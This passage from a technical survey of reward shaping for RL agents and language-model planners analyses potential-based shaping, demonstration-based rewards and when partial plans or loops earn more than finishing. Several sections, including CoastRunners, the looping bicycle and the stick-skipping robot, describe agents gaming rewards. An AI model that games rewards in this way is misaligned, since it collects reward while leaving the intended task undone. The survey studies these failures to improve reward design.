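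where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal. The formula treats the task as five equal stages and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. It was crude, but the agents learned faster with it than without shaping.

Okudo and Yamada (2021), in *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, let the potential depend on the whole history of visited states. The sum still telescopes, because cancellation only requires each potential to appear twice. Their potential is a constant times the number of subgoals reached in order. They asked ten people to name subgoals for navigation tasks, and their agents learned faster with these than with random ones. A language-model agent that conditions on its full history already has most of the information it needs to track this potential, but it can't work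 out its matched prefix exactly unless it has learned what the expert would do.

### What the learner gets from a potential

A guarantee about the best policy does not cover how soon training finds it (see "Why training stalls on the early steps"). That depends partly on the size of the potential. Müller and Kudenko derive that the potential should stay below the goal reward if the agent's value estimates start at 0. With 0.2 per matched action, the potential before the last step of the apple task is 1.8, so putting the apple on the table gives a reward of 1 − 1.8 = −0.8. Finishing is still the best policy, because stopping would give −1.8, but the agent receives a large penalty the first time it finishes.

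Matching one more expert action can earn a negative bonus. Under a linear prefix potential, the move from n to n + 1 matched actions earns an amount proportional to γ(n + 1) − n. With γ = 0.99, this is positive up to the 99th action, zero at the 100th and negative after that. ALFRED's demonstrations average 50 steps, so most of them end before the bonus reaches zero. With γ = 0.9, the bonus reaches zero at the tenth action.

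In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003), Wiewiora proved that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial value estimates already include Φ. The usefulness of shaping therefore depends on the initial estimates it is added to. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent in a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true value of every state. It learned quickly when all its estimates started at 0, but when they started at 1 or −1, it still hadn't settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

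Potential-based shaping helps GRPO even less. With γ = 1, the shaping bonuses add up to the same total for every rollout from the same start, so a group of failed rollouts still contributes nothing to the update, as under the sparse reward. The shaping can only help a learner that uses rewards from individual steps. For GRPO to learn from partial attempts, some failed rollouts must receive more total reward than others, and then the guarantee no longer applies.

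### Plans and demonstrations as potentials

*Plan-based Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2008) turned a plan directly into a potential. The agent moved through a maze of rooms and halls containing six flags. The episode ended when the agent reached the exit, and the reward was proportional to the number of flags it brought. A planning program produced a list of 16 coarse steps, such as moving to room C or taking flag E. A state's potential was the number of the plan step it corresponded to.

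States outside the plan also needed a potential. Setting it to 0 would penalise every detour, which is a serious problem if the plan contains a step that can't work. Instead, the agent kept the potential of the last plan state it had visited, so leaving the plan brought neither a reward nor a penalty.

Without shaping, SARSA, an algorithm that updates its value estimates from each step it experiences, never learned to bring more than one flag to the exit in any of ten runs. It went straight to the exit and picked up a flag on the way. With the plan-based potential, it learned to collect all six flags in only some runs. A second algorithm, DynaQ, also builds a model of the maze and trains on it. It averaged 5.4 flags without shaping and collected all six in every run with the plan-based potential.

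Grześ and Kudenko also tried a potential that increased along every route to the goal, computed from the same coarse description of the maze. This potential contains more information than a single plan, but SARSA did worse with it. The agent explored almost twice as many rooms-and-flags combinations early in training, and it settled on a short route with few flags before it had learned any long route properly. For a hard exploration problem, following one good demonstration may be better than having hints along every route.

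Faulty plans had mixed effects. A plan that missed a shortcut did no harm, because the agent found the shortcut and collected several steps' worth of bonus at once. A plan that relied on a door that didn't exist ruined SARSA's learning, while DynaQ still came close to the best solution. When the plan left out one flag, only DynaQ with plan-based shaping did better than the plan. In theory, none of these errors changes the best policy, but they had a large effect on what the agents learned.

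In 2015, Tim Brys and colleagues built a potential from recorded demonstrations instead of a plan. The potential is highest at a demonstrated state and falls with distance along a bell curve. Unlike the plan-step potential, it doesn't increase towards the end of the demonstration. An agent gains almost nothing by moving from one demonstrated state to the next and loses some potential by straying, so the bonus mainly keeps the agent near the expert's path.

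*Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (Misra, Langford and Artzi, 2017) used a simplified version for a task with written instructions. The agent saw a board with up to 20 blocks and had to move one to a described position, then issue a stop action. It had 81 possible actions, and the demonstrations averaged about 15 steps. One potential rose as the board came closer to the goal position. A second was 1 if the agent was near a demonstrated state and took the expert's action there, and slightly negative otherwise.

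Misra and colleagues' learner maximised only the immediate reward of each action. In potential-based shaping, the added rewards cancel over a whole rollout, so the guarantee doesn't cover this method, as they acknowledge. Its average final error was still lower than the alternatives', at 3.60 block widths, compared with 4.65 for supervised learning and 5.57 for a policy-gradient method that used the same two potentials and the total reward. An agent that did nothing had an error of 5.95.

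Most of the benefit came from the distance potential. Without it, the error rose to 4.33, compared with 3.74 without the demonstration potential. That comparison probably understates the value of the demonstrations, because the agent had also learned from them before reinforcement learning began. When Misra and colleagues removed both uses of the demonstrations, the error was 5.45. When they replaced the task's reward with a plain penalty for distance from the goal, the error rose to 8.36, which was worse than doing nothing.

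Misra and colleagues' agent often came close to the goal and then failed to stop. Its closest distance to the goal averaged 2.72 block widths, and in 55% of attempts it used all 40 permitted steps. They attributed this to the agent rarely reaching the goal during training, which gave it little practice at stopping there.

Closeness to a demonstration is hard to measure because two states can look alike and still be many actions apart. *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis* (Koprulu, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaced the hand-made distance with a learned estimate of how quickly the agent could get from one state to another, trained on earlier practice at other tasks. The potential adds this estimate to $\gamma^{H-t}$, which increases along the demonstration, where t is the state's step and H is the step of the final action. Goal states have a potential of 1 instead of 0, which leaves an extra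 $\gamma^N$ in the return of a rollout that succeeds in N steps. Every success gets this extra return, and quicker successes get more, so it doesn't favour a worse way of finishing.

Koprulu and colleagues also started the agent's discount factor at 0 and raised it gradually during training, while keeping the original γ in the shaping formula. At 0, the agent picks the action that most increases the potential. When the discount factors differ, the sum of shaping rewards no longer telescopes, so the agent depends on the quality of the demonstrations until the two factors match at the end of training. Koprulu and colleagues report that this sped up learning considerably.

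### Letting failed rollouts keep their bonuses

Potential-based shaping takes back every bonus from a failed rollout, which can remove much of the help an agent needs when it has never succeeded. *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) takes bonuses back only from successful rollouts. Its agents followed instructions such as "put the red ball next to the green key" in BabyAI, a simple grid world. One trained classifier recognised when the agent had completed a smaller instruction, such as going to the red ball. A second learned from the agent's own successes which smaller instructions were relevant to the task. The agent earned a bonus λ for each relevant instruction it completed, at most once per episode.

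If the agent succeeds, the last step's reward becomes

$$r'_N = r_N - \sum_{t \in T} \gamma^{\,t-N}\lambda$$

where T is the set of steps at which it earned a bonus. The exponent is negative, so the deduction is slightly larger than the bonuses and cancels them exactly after discounting. Every successful rollout thus has the same return as under the sparse reward. A failed rollout keeps its bonuses, so λ has to be small enough that no failure can beat a success. Mirchandani and colleagues use the bound

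$$\lambda < \frac{\gamma^H r_H}{|G|}$$

where H is the maximum number of steps, $r_H$ is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment and |G| is the number of bonuses available.

In the apple task with γ = 1, stopping after nine actions earns 0.9 under this scheme and finishing earns 1. The margin is much wider with plain bonuses, where finishing earns 2.0. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 30 actions and ten possible bonuses, the bound on λ is about 0.074. A bonus of 0.1 would therefore be too large, because an agent that took 30 actions to finish would earn less than one that quickly matched nine actions and gave up. The designer can loosen the bound if they know that a good agent needs far fewer steps than the limit.

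Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with an unshaped agent and an earlier language-based bonus on six kinds of task, with three training runs for each method. ELLA learned faster where the reward was hardest to find, such as when the agent needed a key of the right colour to open a door. It made no difference on tasks that consisted mostly of going to an object. The gains were marginal on a set of over 1.5 million compound instructions, where the agent rarely saw the same one twice and the relevance classifier was inaccurate. ELLA also needed about 15,000 labelled examples for each smaller instruction.

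Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, weaken the guarantee further. They require only that an optimal agent under the new reward ends up where an optimal agent would have under the old one, though it may take a different and slower route. They define the optimal final volume as the smallest set of states where the original optimal agent is certain to be after some finite time, and call their method final-volume-preserving shaping.

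This allows a running payment. The agent gets 1 for every time step in the goal region and at most Δ elsewhere, where Δ is less than 1. If it needs $t_0$ steps to reach the goal for good, then moving on beats waiting as long as

$$\gamma > \Delta^{1/(t_0-1)}$$

In the worst case, with Δ = 0.9 and ten steps, γ has to be above 0.988. If the reward increases with every step towards the goal, any γ works. Both results assume that the agent can stay at the goal and collect a reward of 1 at every step. In the example tabulated above, the episode ends on completion, which is why waiting at the table earned so much more than finishing. The method therefore doesn't carry over directly to a game like ALFWorld, which ends when the player wins.

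Schubert and colleagues tested the running reward on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table. The plan was a sequence of states that didn't account for random errors in the robot's movements, so the robot couldn't follow it exactly. The reward depended on how close the robot was to the nearest planned state and how far along the plan that state was. Some of the 40 agents given this reward succeeded consistently after about 300 practice rollouts. None of the agents with potential-based shaping or no shaping did so within 1,500, even though Schubert and colleagues had tuned the potential separately. In a slightly easier pushing task, most of the agents with the running reward succeeded consistently, compared with one of the 40 with potential-based shaping.

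Potential-based shaping and a running reward differ when, for example, an agent walks to the right place, fails to pick up a flag there and walks away again. Under potential-based shaping, the deduction for leaving cancels the bonus for arriving, so after that rollout the agent has no reason to prefer the right direction at the start. With a running reward, some of the reward remains, and the agent can learn from it.

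### Potentials from vision-language models

All these methods need a plan, a demonstration or labelled examples. Recent work tries to get the potential from a general-purpose model instead. Zhang and colleagues used a language model for this in 2025, but someone had to write code that translated the environment's states and actions into text. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, avoid that step with a model that takes images. They show it two camera images and a short description of the goal, and ask which image is closer to the goal. A smaller network learns a score r(s) that agrees with these answers, and the potential is

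$$\Phi(s) = 0.9\,\sigma(r(s))$$

or 0 if the episode has ended. The function σ squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the factor 0.9 keeps the potential below the goal reward of 1.

The models were small and open, with 8 and 16 billion parameters, and their answers were poor. Accuracy on seven robot tasks ranged from 48% to 75%, where always choosing the same position would score 49.5%. One model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whichever image that was. Even so, agents with this potential learned faster than agents with only the sparse reward on all five tasks where the model did better than chance, including opening a window and a microwave. The improvement was slight on the two tasks at chance level, opening a door and a drawer.

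Müller and Kudenko compared the potential-based version with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the same kind of learned score directly as a reward. They added the sparse reward to RL-VLM-F to make the comparison fair. RL-VLM-F matched the potential-based version on two tasks, but on three others errors in the score led its agents to worse policies. In another test, on the door task, they replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set. Agents with the potential still learned to open the door when every answer was wrong, although they started more slowly. The answers began to speed up learning at about 60% accuracy.

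This potential depends only on the current image, so it needs no progress index and is the same however the agent got there. It can't reward a step that leaves no visible trace, such as heating the apple.

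## When stopping partway earns as much as finishing

In the simplest case, an agent earns each bonus once, keeps it whatever happens later, and receives no penalty for its actions. It then can't do better by stopping early. If it stops after n matched actions, it gets nothing more. If it continues, it may earn further bonuses, and with probability q it finishes and gets the completion reward R. These rewards are never negative, even after discounting, so continuing is at least as good as stopping. The two options tie only if the agent has no chance of either finishing or earning another bonus.

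A partial plan can still earn more than a complete plan that takes a different route. In the apple task, with 0.1 for each matched action and 1 for completion, suppose the expert's apple in the fridge is slippery, and the agent drops it at the last step in four attempts out of five. A second apple sits on the counter. An agent that uses the counter apple always succeeds, but it departs from the expert sequence at the first action and earns only the completion reward of 1. An agent that follows the expert earns 0.9 for the first nine actions, plus 1.1 in the one attempt in five that works, for an average of 1.12. The best policy under this reward therefore fails 80% of the time, although a policy that never fails is available. With a bonus below about 0.087 per action, using the counter apple would earn more.

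### Costs and risks

Stopping can become strictly better once actions cost something. Designers often charge a small amount per action to discourage wandering, and a real robot uses up time and may break things. If one action remains, costs c and succeeds with probability q, the agent should stop when

$$qR < c$$

If each try has a chance q = 0.05 of earning a reward R = 1 and always deducts c = 0.1, the agent gains 0.05 on average and loses 0.1, so it should stop. A penalty for failure has a similar effect. If trying deducts nothing but dropping the apple deducts 0.1, the agent should stop when its chance of success is below about 9%.

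The bonuses for earlier actions don't appear in this inequality because the agent keeps them either way, but they do affect whether it gets that far. Suppose every action carries a penalty of 0.1, the first nine always work and the last works 5% of the time. Without bonuses, the full plan incurs a total penalty of 1 and earns 0.05 on average, so the best policy is to do nothing. With a one-off bonus of 0.15 for each matched action, each of the first nine actions yields a net reward of 0.05, while the tenth still loses about 0.04 on average. The best policy is then to perform nine actions and stop. A designer who tracked only the match score would see it rise to 0.9 and stay there.

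How much of this is a flaw in the reward depends on why q is low. If the gripper can't hold the apple, stopping is the right decision given those penalties. If the agent just needs more practice at the last action, a better policy exists, in which q is close to 1 and finishing earns much more than stopping. But the agent has to be penalised for many failures to learn that policy, and once it has learned to stop, it gets no more practice.

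### Payment for every time step

When an agent receives a reward at every step, waiting can earn more than finishing, even if actions carry no penalty. In the apple task, waiting at the table until the 30-action limit earns 23.4, while finishing at once earns 6.5. The completion reward would have to rise from 1 to above 17.9 for finishing at once to earn more. Without a time limit, waiting for a reward of v per step has a discounted return of v/(1 − γ), which is 90 for v = 0.9 and γ = 0.99.

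Adversarial imitation learning has this problem too, but with a learned reward. A classifier, called the discriminator, learns to tell the expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D(s, a), the estimated probability that action a in state s came from the expert. At every step, the agent gets a reward that increases with D. One common choice is −log(1 − D), which is never negative.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A second agent reaches state 2, steps back to state 1, returns to state 2 and then goes to the goal. Stepping back earns close to 0 because the expert never does it, but the agent is rewarded again for moving from 1 to 2. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the detour is unprofitable only if the move from 1 to 2 earns less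 than about 2% of what the final move earns. With a fully trained discriminator, it earns 63%. The move from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's moves and half of the looping agent's, so the discriminator's output, D, is 0.5. The final move makes up half of the expert's moves but only a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3, which isn't much higher.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an agent that never finishes. They assume a perfect discriminator that pays r for the expert's action in each state and 0 for anything else. The agent follows an expert sequence of p actions up to the last one, then alternates between a wrong action and a right one forever. In the apple task, it could walk away from the table and back again. Counting from the moment when it could have finished, looping is at least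 as good as finishing if

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}\,r \ge r$$

which holds for any γ of 0.618 or more. At γ = 0.99 the loop is worth about 50 times as much as the final action. A completion reward would help only if it were nearly 49 times r.

Both calculations leave out time limits. An agent that knows the limit can do better by waiting until the last permitted action and then finishing. In the apple task, this earns 24.5, compared with 23.4 for waiting at the table to the end. So the best policy under that running reward does complete the task, but twenty steps late. It leaves no time for a second try if the apple slips, and an agent can follow it only if it can count its steps.

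Making every reward negative, as log D does, creates the opposite problem. Each step lowers the agent's total reward, so the agent tries to end the episode quickly. This helps if completing the task is the only way to end the episode. In two simple grid worlds, Jena and colleagues found that agents could learn the task with D fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations. But many tasks can also end in failure. In one of their grid worlds, the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. In another, the agent must cross a room with lava in it, and touching the lava ends the episode. In the environments where episodes could end in failure, agents with the negative reward settled on inferior policies.

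Jena and colleagues recommend the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive for actions that look like the expert's and negative for others. The penalty for walking away from the table then equals the reward for walking back, so under a perfect discriminator the loop is worth less than finishing for any γ. A real discriminator gives less balanced rewards, especially early in training. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that an untrained agent is easy to tell from an expert, so this reward is mostly negative at first, and agents often learn to end the episode early. Kostrikov and colleagues prefer to learn a separate reward for the state after the episode has ended. Jena and colleagues object that if much of the reward comes from ending the episode, the agent may not learn to tell a good ending from a bad one.

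### Bonuses the agent can earn twice

The bicycle agent in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) rode in circles because each lap earned the same reward again.

If an agent can earn a bonus b once every L steps, the loop is worth

$$\frac{b}{1-\gamma^{L}}$$

counted from the first payment. Suppose the apple task gives 0.1 every time the agent opens the fridge. Opening and closing it takes two actions, so with γ = 0.99 the loop is worth 5.0, while following the expert to the end earns at most 2.0. A small bonus is no protection if the agent can repeat it often enough. A bonus of 0.03 would still make the loop worth 1.5, more than the completion reward.

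OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, in which players score by hitting targets along the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Their agent instead found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, hitting each one whenever it reappeared. It crashed into other boats, repeatedly caught fire and never finished, but its score was on average 20% higher than human players'. OpenAI suggests learning from demonstrations as one remedy, since nearly all human players would try to finish. That works if the agent imitates the whole race, but if the designer uses the demonstration to reward each expert-like move, the agent may again have a reason to circle.

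A counter that only goes up, such as the progress index, prevents this kind of repetition, and so does potential-based shaping.

### Waiting, dawdling and skipping in video matching

When the demonstration is a video, the reward can favour a partial plan in less obvious ways. Huey and colleagues show this in small grid worlds where the demonstrator can jump several squares between frames, but the agent moves one square at a time.

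Optimal transport ignores order, so an agent that goes around the grid the wrong way gets as much reward as one that does the task correctly. Dynamic time warping penalises the reversed route, but it can give an agent that stalls partway as much reward as one that finishes. Suppose a demonstration on a row of numbered squares has three frames, at squares 0, 2 and 4, and the agent has seven frames. A good agent goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and stays at 4. Squares 1 and 3 are each one step from the nearest demonstrated square, so its total distance from the demonstration is 2. A second agent goes 0, 1, 2, stays at 2 until its last move and ends on 3. Its distance is 1 for square 1 and 1 for ending one short of square 4, so its total is also 2, even though it spent most of the attempt at square 2 and never reached the end. In Huey and colleagues' robot experiments, an agent trained with dynamic time warping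 got stuck at an intermediate stage in this way when it had to pull up a lever.

TemporalOT can even rank the unfinished attempt higher, because it matches a roughly equal share of the agent's time to each frame of the demonstration. In the grid example, a slow agent that spends two steps at each early position and runs out of time gets more reward than one that moves steadily and finishes. The same thing happened when a robot had to open a door. The demonstration video went quickly through everything after the gripper caught the handle, but the agent trained with TemporalOT spread its time evenly over the frames, opened the door too slowly and failed.

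Huey and colleagues prove two propositions about ordered coverage (ORCA), their own reward. The first concerns two agents that both reach stage j at time t and differ only in whether they have already been at stage j − 1. The agent that has been there gets the higher reward at time t. In the second, two agents are at stage j − 1, and one stays while the other moves closer to stage j than either has been before. The one that moves gets the higher reward. The proof uses the fact that coverage of stage j is the best value so far of

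$$C_{i,\,j-1}\,P_{i,\,j}$$

over all time steps i up to t. Both agents have the same coverage of stage j − 1, and the moving agent multiplies it by a larger P.

These results compare the reward at a single moment for two rollouts that are otherwise the same, so they don't guarantee that the best policy finishes the task. The second proof also assumes that the later frames' values are equal for both agents, although moving towards one frame usually changes the distance to the others.

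ORCA gives a reward at every step, so it matters whether finishing ends the episode. With the three-frame apple demonstration, an agent that has matched the first two frames with P = 0.9 each, and has P = 0.2 for the third, gets 0.16 per step while it waits at the microwave and 0.73 per step at the table. Moving on is clearly better if the episode continues after the agent finishes, but if finishing ended the episode, waiting five steps would earn more. Huey and colleagues avoid this by using fixed-length episodes, in which the agent can stay in the final state and keep collecting reward.

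### How ORCA's agents did

The main tests used ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, with demonstrations from scripted policies. Huey and colleagues kept the first fifth of each video at normal speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. The score is the number of time steps an agent spends in the successful state, divided by the number for the expert. An average of 0.50 is therefore not a 50% success rate, and an agent that finishes sooner than the expert can score above 1. In the second set of tasks, a simulated humanoid had to move its arms into a given pose without falling over. These tasks had no expert, so the score is the number of successful steps out of 120.

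| Reward | Meta-World, altered speed | Meta-World, normal speed | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA, after pretraining | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |
| ORCA only | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| Progress index with a distance threshold | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |

Pretraining here means training on the TemporalOT reward for the first half of training and on ORCA for the second half. On the altered videos, ORCA leads by a wide margin, and the plain progress index comes second, ahead of all three alignment methods. Scores vary widely by task. With pretraining, ORCA scored 1.25 on pushing a bottle with a stick and 0.89 on opening a door, but 0.04 or less on inserting a block into a hole, pushing a cylinder and putting a ball through a hoop. At normal speed, ORCA's lead over optimal transport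 is much smaller, so its gains come mainly from handling bad timing.

Huey and colleagues report that ORCA improved on TemporalOT 6.6-fold on the humanoid tasks. Plain optimal transport did better than TemporalOT there, and ORCA's improvement over it is about threefold, or fourfold without pretraining. Pretraining hurt because the agents learned almost nothing from TemporalOT and then had only half the time to learn from ORCA. The humanoid agents also had help beyond the one video. Ordinary image networks gave noisy rewards, so Huey and colleagues trained a network on about 9,000 labelled images to predict joint positions, and added a reward for staying upright.

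In the stick-pushing task, an agent can still earn reward despite skipping a step. The robot has to pick up a stick and use it to push a bottle to a target. At normal speed, agents trained on ORCA alone scored 0 because they went straight for the bottle and never picked up the stick. The arm starts near the stick, so the agent gets partial credit for the grasping frames without grasping anything, and it can then match the pushing frames well. Pretraining taught the agent to spend time on every stage and raised the score to 0.48.

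Huey and colleagues describe the shortcut as a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves although better ones exist. Their pretrained agents kept grasping the stick under the same reward, which supports this. But a shortcut may sometimes earn more discounted reward than finishing the task. Huey and colleagues used a discount factor of γ = 0.9 on Meta-World, and $0.9^{10}$ is 0.35. An agent that saves ten steps by skipping the grasp starts collecting the final rewards ten steps sooner. Ignoring what it earns before then, it comes out ahead if it keeps more than 35% of the reward per step. It may keep more than that. In the Meta-World tests, a frame at a distance of 0.1 from the demonstration still has P = 0.90, so if the image network represents a gripper with the stick and one without it almost identically, missing a few grasping frames reduces the reward only slightly.

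### A guarantee for prefix rewards

Wu and colleagues score each plan once, so their household planner can't gain reward by waiting or repeating a bonus. A plan that matches all k remaining expert actions scores 1, and one that stops a step short scores less. But the match score also replaces the completion reward, and it excludes everything after a plan first departs from the expert's, so stopping there earns as much as finishing. In the apple task, a plan that leaves the fridge open scores 0.11 whether it goes on to deliver the hot apple or ends right after "take apple".

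Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that training on this score is nonetheless a reasonable substitute for training on task success. They consider a policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where y is a plan, r(y) is its reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term penalises the policy for moving away from that model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The best policy has a known form:

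$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Let δ* be the largest difference, over all possible plans, between the prefix score and the success reward. Replacing one reward with the other changes the exponent for any plan by at most δ*/β. The constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1 changes by at most the same factor, so the log-probability of each plan changes by at most 2δ*/β. This limits the KL divergence between the two best policies, and a standard inequality turns that into

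$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi^*_{\mathrm{prefix}},\, \pi^*_{\mathrm{success}}) \le \sqrt{\delta^*/\beta}$$

The total-variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one set of plans. If it were 0.1, their success rates could differ by at most ten percentage points.

TV cannot exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if β is greater than δ*. A near-miss scores up to (k − 1)/(k + 1), so δ* is at least 0.82 for a ten-step plan, 0.5 for three steps and 0.33 for two. With k = 10 and β = 0.04, for example, the bound is 4.5, which rules out nothing.

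A large enough β makes the bound informative, but it also prevents the model from learning much. Suppose the starting model completes the apple task 2.8% of the time. With β = 1, the best policy under the success reward completes it 7.3% of the time, and the bound is still 0.90. Lowering the bound to 0.1 requires a β of about 82, and the best policy then completes the task 2.83% of the time. The two policies are close because both remain close to the starting model.

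Wu and colleagues list the initial weight of the KL penalty as 0.0. The proof requires this weight, β, to be positive, so the bound doesn't cover the model they trained. They call the β in the proof "effective", perhaps because small learning steps and early stopping also keep a model near its starting point, but they don't estimate the value of β. The bound also omits the format reward, which can add as much as 0.5 to each plan's score during training.

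Without the penalty, a simpler argument supports the prefix score. Only a plan that matches all the expert's remaining actions scores 1, and if the demonstration works, that plan also completes the task. The best plan under the prefix score is therefore among the best under the success reward. This holds for any k and needs no bound, but it assumes the model can infer the expert's plan from one image and the history of actions.

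### Valid plans that diverge early

The bound gets worse if the task has other solutions. For the ten-step apple plan, δ* rises from 0.82 to 0.89 if leaving the fridge open also works, and to 1 if a successful plan can start with a different action. The increase is larger for short plans, where δ* would otherwise be smaller.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that household tasks often have several valid solutions. Their answer is that the gap between the rewards stays bounded, so training on the prefix score remains "directionally aligned" with task success. A limit on the size of the gap doesn't establish that, because the two rewards can rank the same pair of plans in opposite orders. Take a group of eight rollouts, the number they use for GRPO. One copies the expert in full, six stop a step short and one leaves the fridge open but completes the task. Ignoring the format reward, their advantages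 are:

| Rollouts | Task completed | Prefix score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | yes | 1 | +1.0 |
| Six that stop after nine actions | no | 0.82 | +0.3 |
| One that leaves the fridge open | yes | 0.11 | −2.6 |

The update makes the unfinished plan more likely and strongly discourages one of the two plans that work. Wu and colleagues' filter, which discards groups with too few perfect scores, would keep this group because one rollout in eight is perfect. If full copies become more common, the update stops favouring the unfinished plan. In a group with four full copies and four rollouts that stop short, those that stop short get −1. The penalty for leaving the fridge open lasts as long as some rollouts do so.

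Wu and colleagues also tested their method with imperfect demonstrations by inserting irrelevant actions and unnecessary trips into some of the expert sequences. The success rate on EB-ALFRED fell by 2.8 percentage points with 10% of the sequences altered, and by 8.4 points with 20% altered. This is reassuring about sloppy demonstrations, but the test didn't address alternative solutions like the open-fridge plan, which is good but differs from a good demonstration. A more direct test would run the low-scoring plans in the simulator and count how many complete the task.

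Two features of the set-up probably make stopping short less harmful than the table suggests. At test time, the model writes a new plan if the old one runs out before the task is complete, so a plan that stops before the apple is put down doesn't necessarily end the attempt. Each demonstration also supplies one training prompt per step, so some prompts begin with only the last action left. In those, k is 1, and the model gets the full match score for putting the apple on the table and nothing for stopping.

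## Why training stalls on the early steps

Sometimes a partial plan is the best policy (see "When stopping partway earns as much as finishing"). But even when continuing carries no penalty and the policy that earns the most reward completes the whole task, training may never reach that policy, because the agent learns from its own rollouts and few of them contain the late steps.

### The learning signal at each step

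Suppose an agent gets each of the ten actions in the apple task right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. It matches at least j actions with probability $0.7^j$, so its expected matched prefix is

$$0.7 + 0.7^2 + \dots + 0.7^{10} = 2.27$$

A typical rollout goes wrong at about the point where the agent should take the apple out of the fridge.

Let $p_i$ be the probability that the agent gets action i right. The expected linear prefix score is

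$$E = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_1 p_2 \cdots p_j$$

The derivative of E with respect to $p_i$ measures how much the agent gains from a small improvement at action i. Only the terms with j ≥ i contain $p_i$, and if every action has the same probability p, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial p_i} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=i}^{k} p^{\,j-1}$$

The first action appears in all ten terms, so its derivative is 0.324. The tenth appears only in the last term, so its derivative is $0.1 \times 0.7^9$, or 0.0040. The first action's signal is therefore about 80 times as strong. The quadratic score multiplies term j by 2j/(k + 1), which gives late actions more weight and reduces the ratio to 24. Under a sparse reward, E is $p^k$, and every action has the same derivative, $p^{k-1}$.

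| Reward | Action 1 | Action 5 | Action 10 | First divided by last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear prefix | 0.324 | 0.071 | 0.0040 | 80 |
| Quadratic prefix | 0.179 | 0.084 | 0.0073 | 24 |
| Sparse | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1 |
| Linear prefix plus 1 for completion | 0.364 | 0.111 | 0.044 | 8 |

Compared with the sparse reward, the linear prefix score makes the signal for the first action eight times stronger. It makes the signal for the last action ten times weaker, because that action adds only 0.1 to the score.

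The sparse reward looks best in this table, but the figures are averages over infinitely many rollouts. A real learner has to estimate them from a limited sample, and only 2.8% of rollouts earn any sparse reward, whereas 70% earn some prefix reward. Adding a completion reward to the prefix score combines the sparse reward's better averages with the prefix reward's more frequent signal. The household planners of Wu and colleagues and of Liu and colleagues don't add a completion reward.

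### Learning the steps in order

The imbalance shrinks as the agent improves. Once the agent reliably gets the first nine actions right, nearly every rollout reaches the tenth, and the tenth action's signal under the linear score rises from 0.004 to almost 0.1. In a good case, the agent learns the actions roughly in order, and the bias toward early steps only slows training.

Reinforcement learning often progresses like this even without a demonstration. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) trace this to the agent producing its own training data, so that its current skills determine what it practises next. They show that this can make performance rise through a series of plateaus, with the agent learning one thing at a time even where learning several at once would be faster.

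How long a plateau lasts probably depends on how much harder the next step is. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for transformers, the networks behind language models. The transformers are trained on reasoning problems of mixed difficulty and rewarded only for the final answer. If difficulty rises smoothly, each level becomes learnable as the model masters the one below it. If difficulty jumps, training plateaus for a long time before progress resumes. The theory concerns separate problems rather than the steps of one demonstration, but nine easy actions followed by a hard one would be a similar jump.

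The size of that gap matters because training adjusts a preference z for each action, not the action's probability p directly. In the simplest case, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.21 when p is 0.7, but only 0.02 when p is 0.02 or 0.98. The agent therefore learns slowly about actions it almost always or almost never takes.

Suppose the agent gets each of the first nine actions right 99% of the time and the tenth 2% of the time. Under the linear prefix score, the derivative with respect to the first action's preference is 0.0086, and for the tenth it is 0.0018. Training therefore pushes almost five times as hard on the first action, going to the fridge, which the agent has already mastered, as on the tenth, putting the apple on the table. With an extra reward of 1 for completing the task, the derivatives become 0.0088 and 0.0197,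 so the tenth action gets the stronger push.

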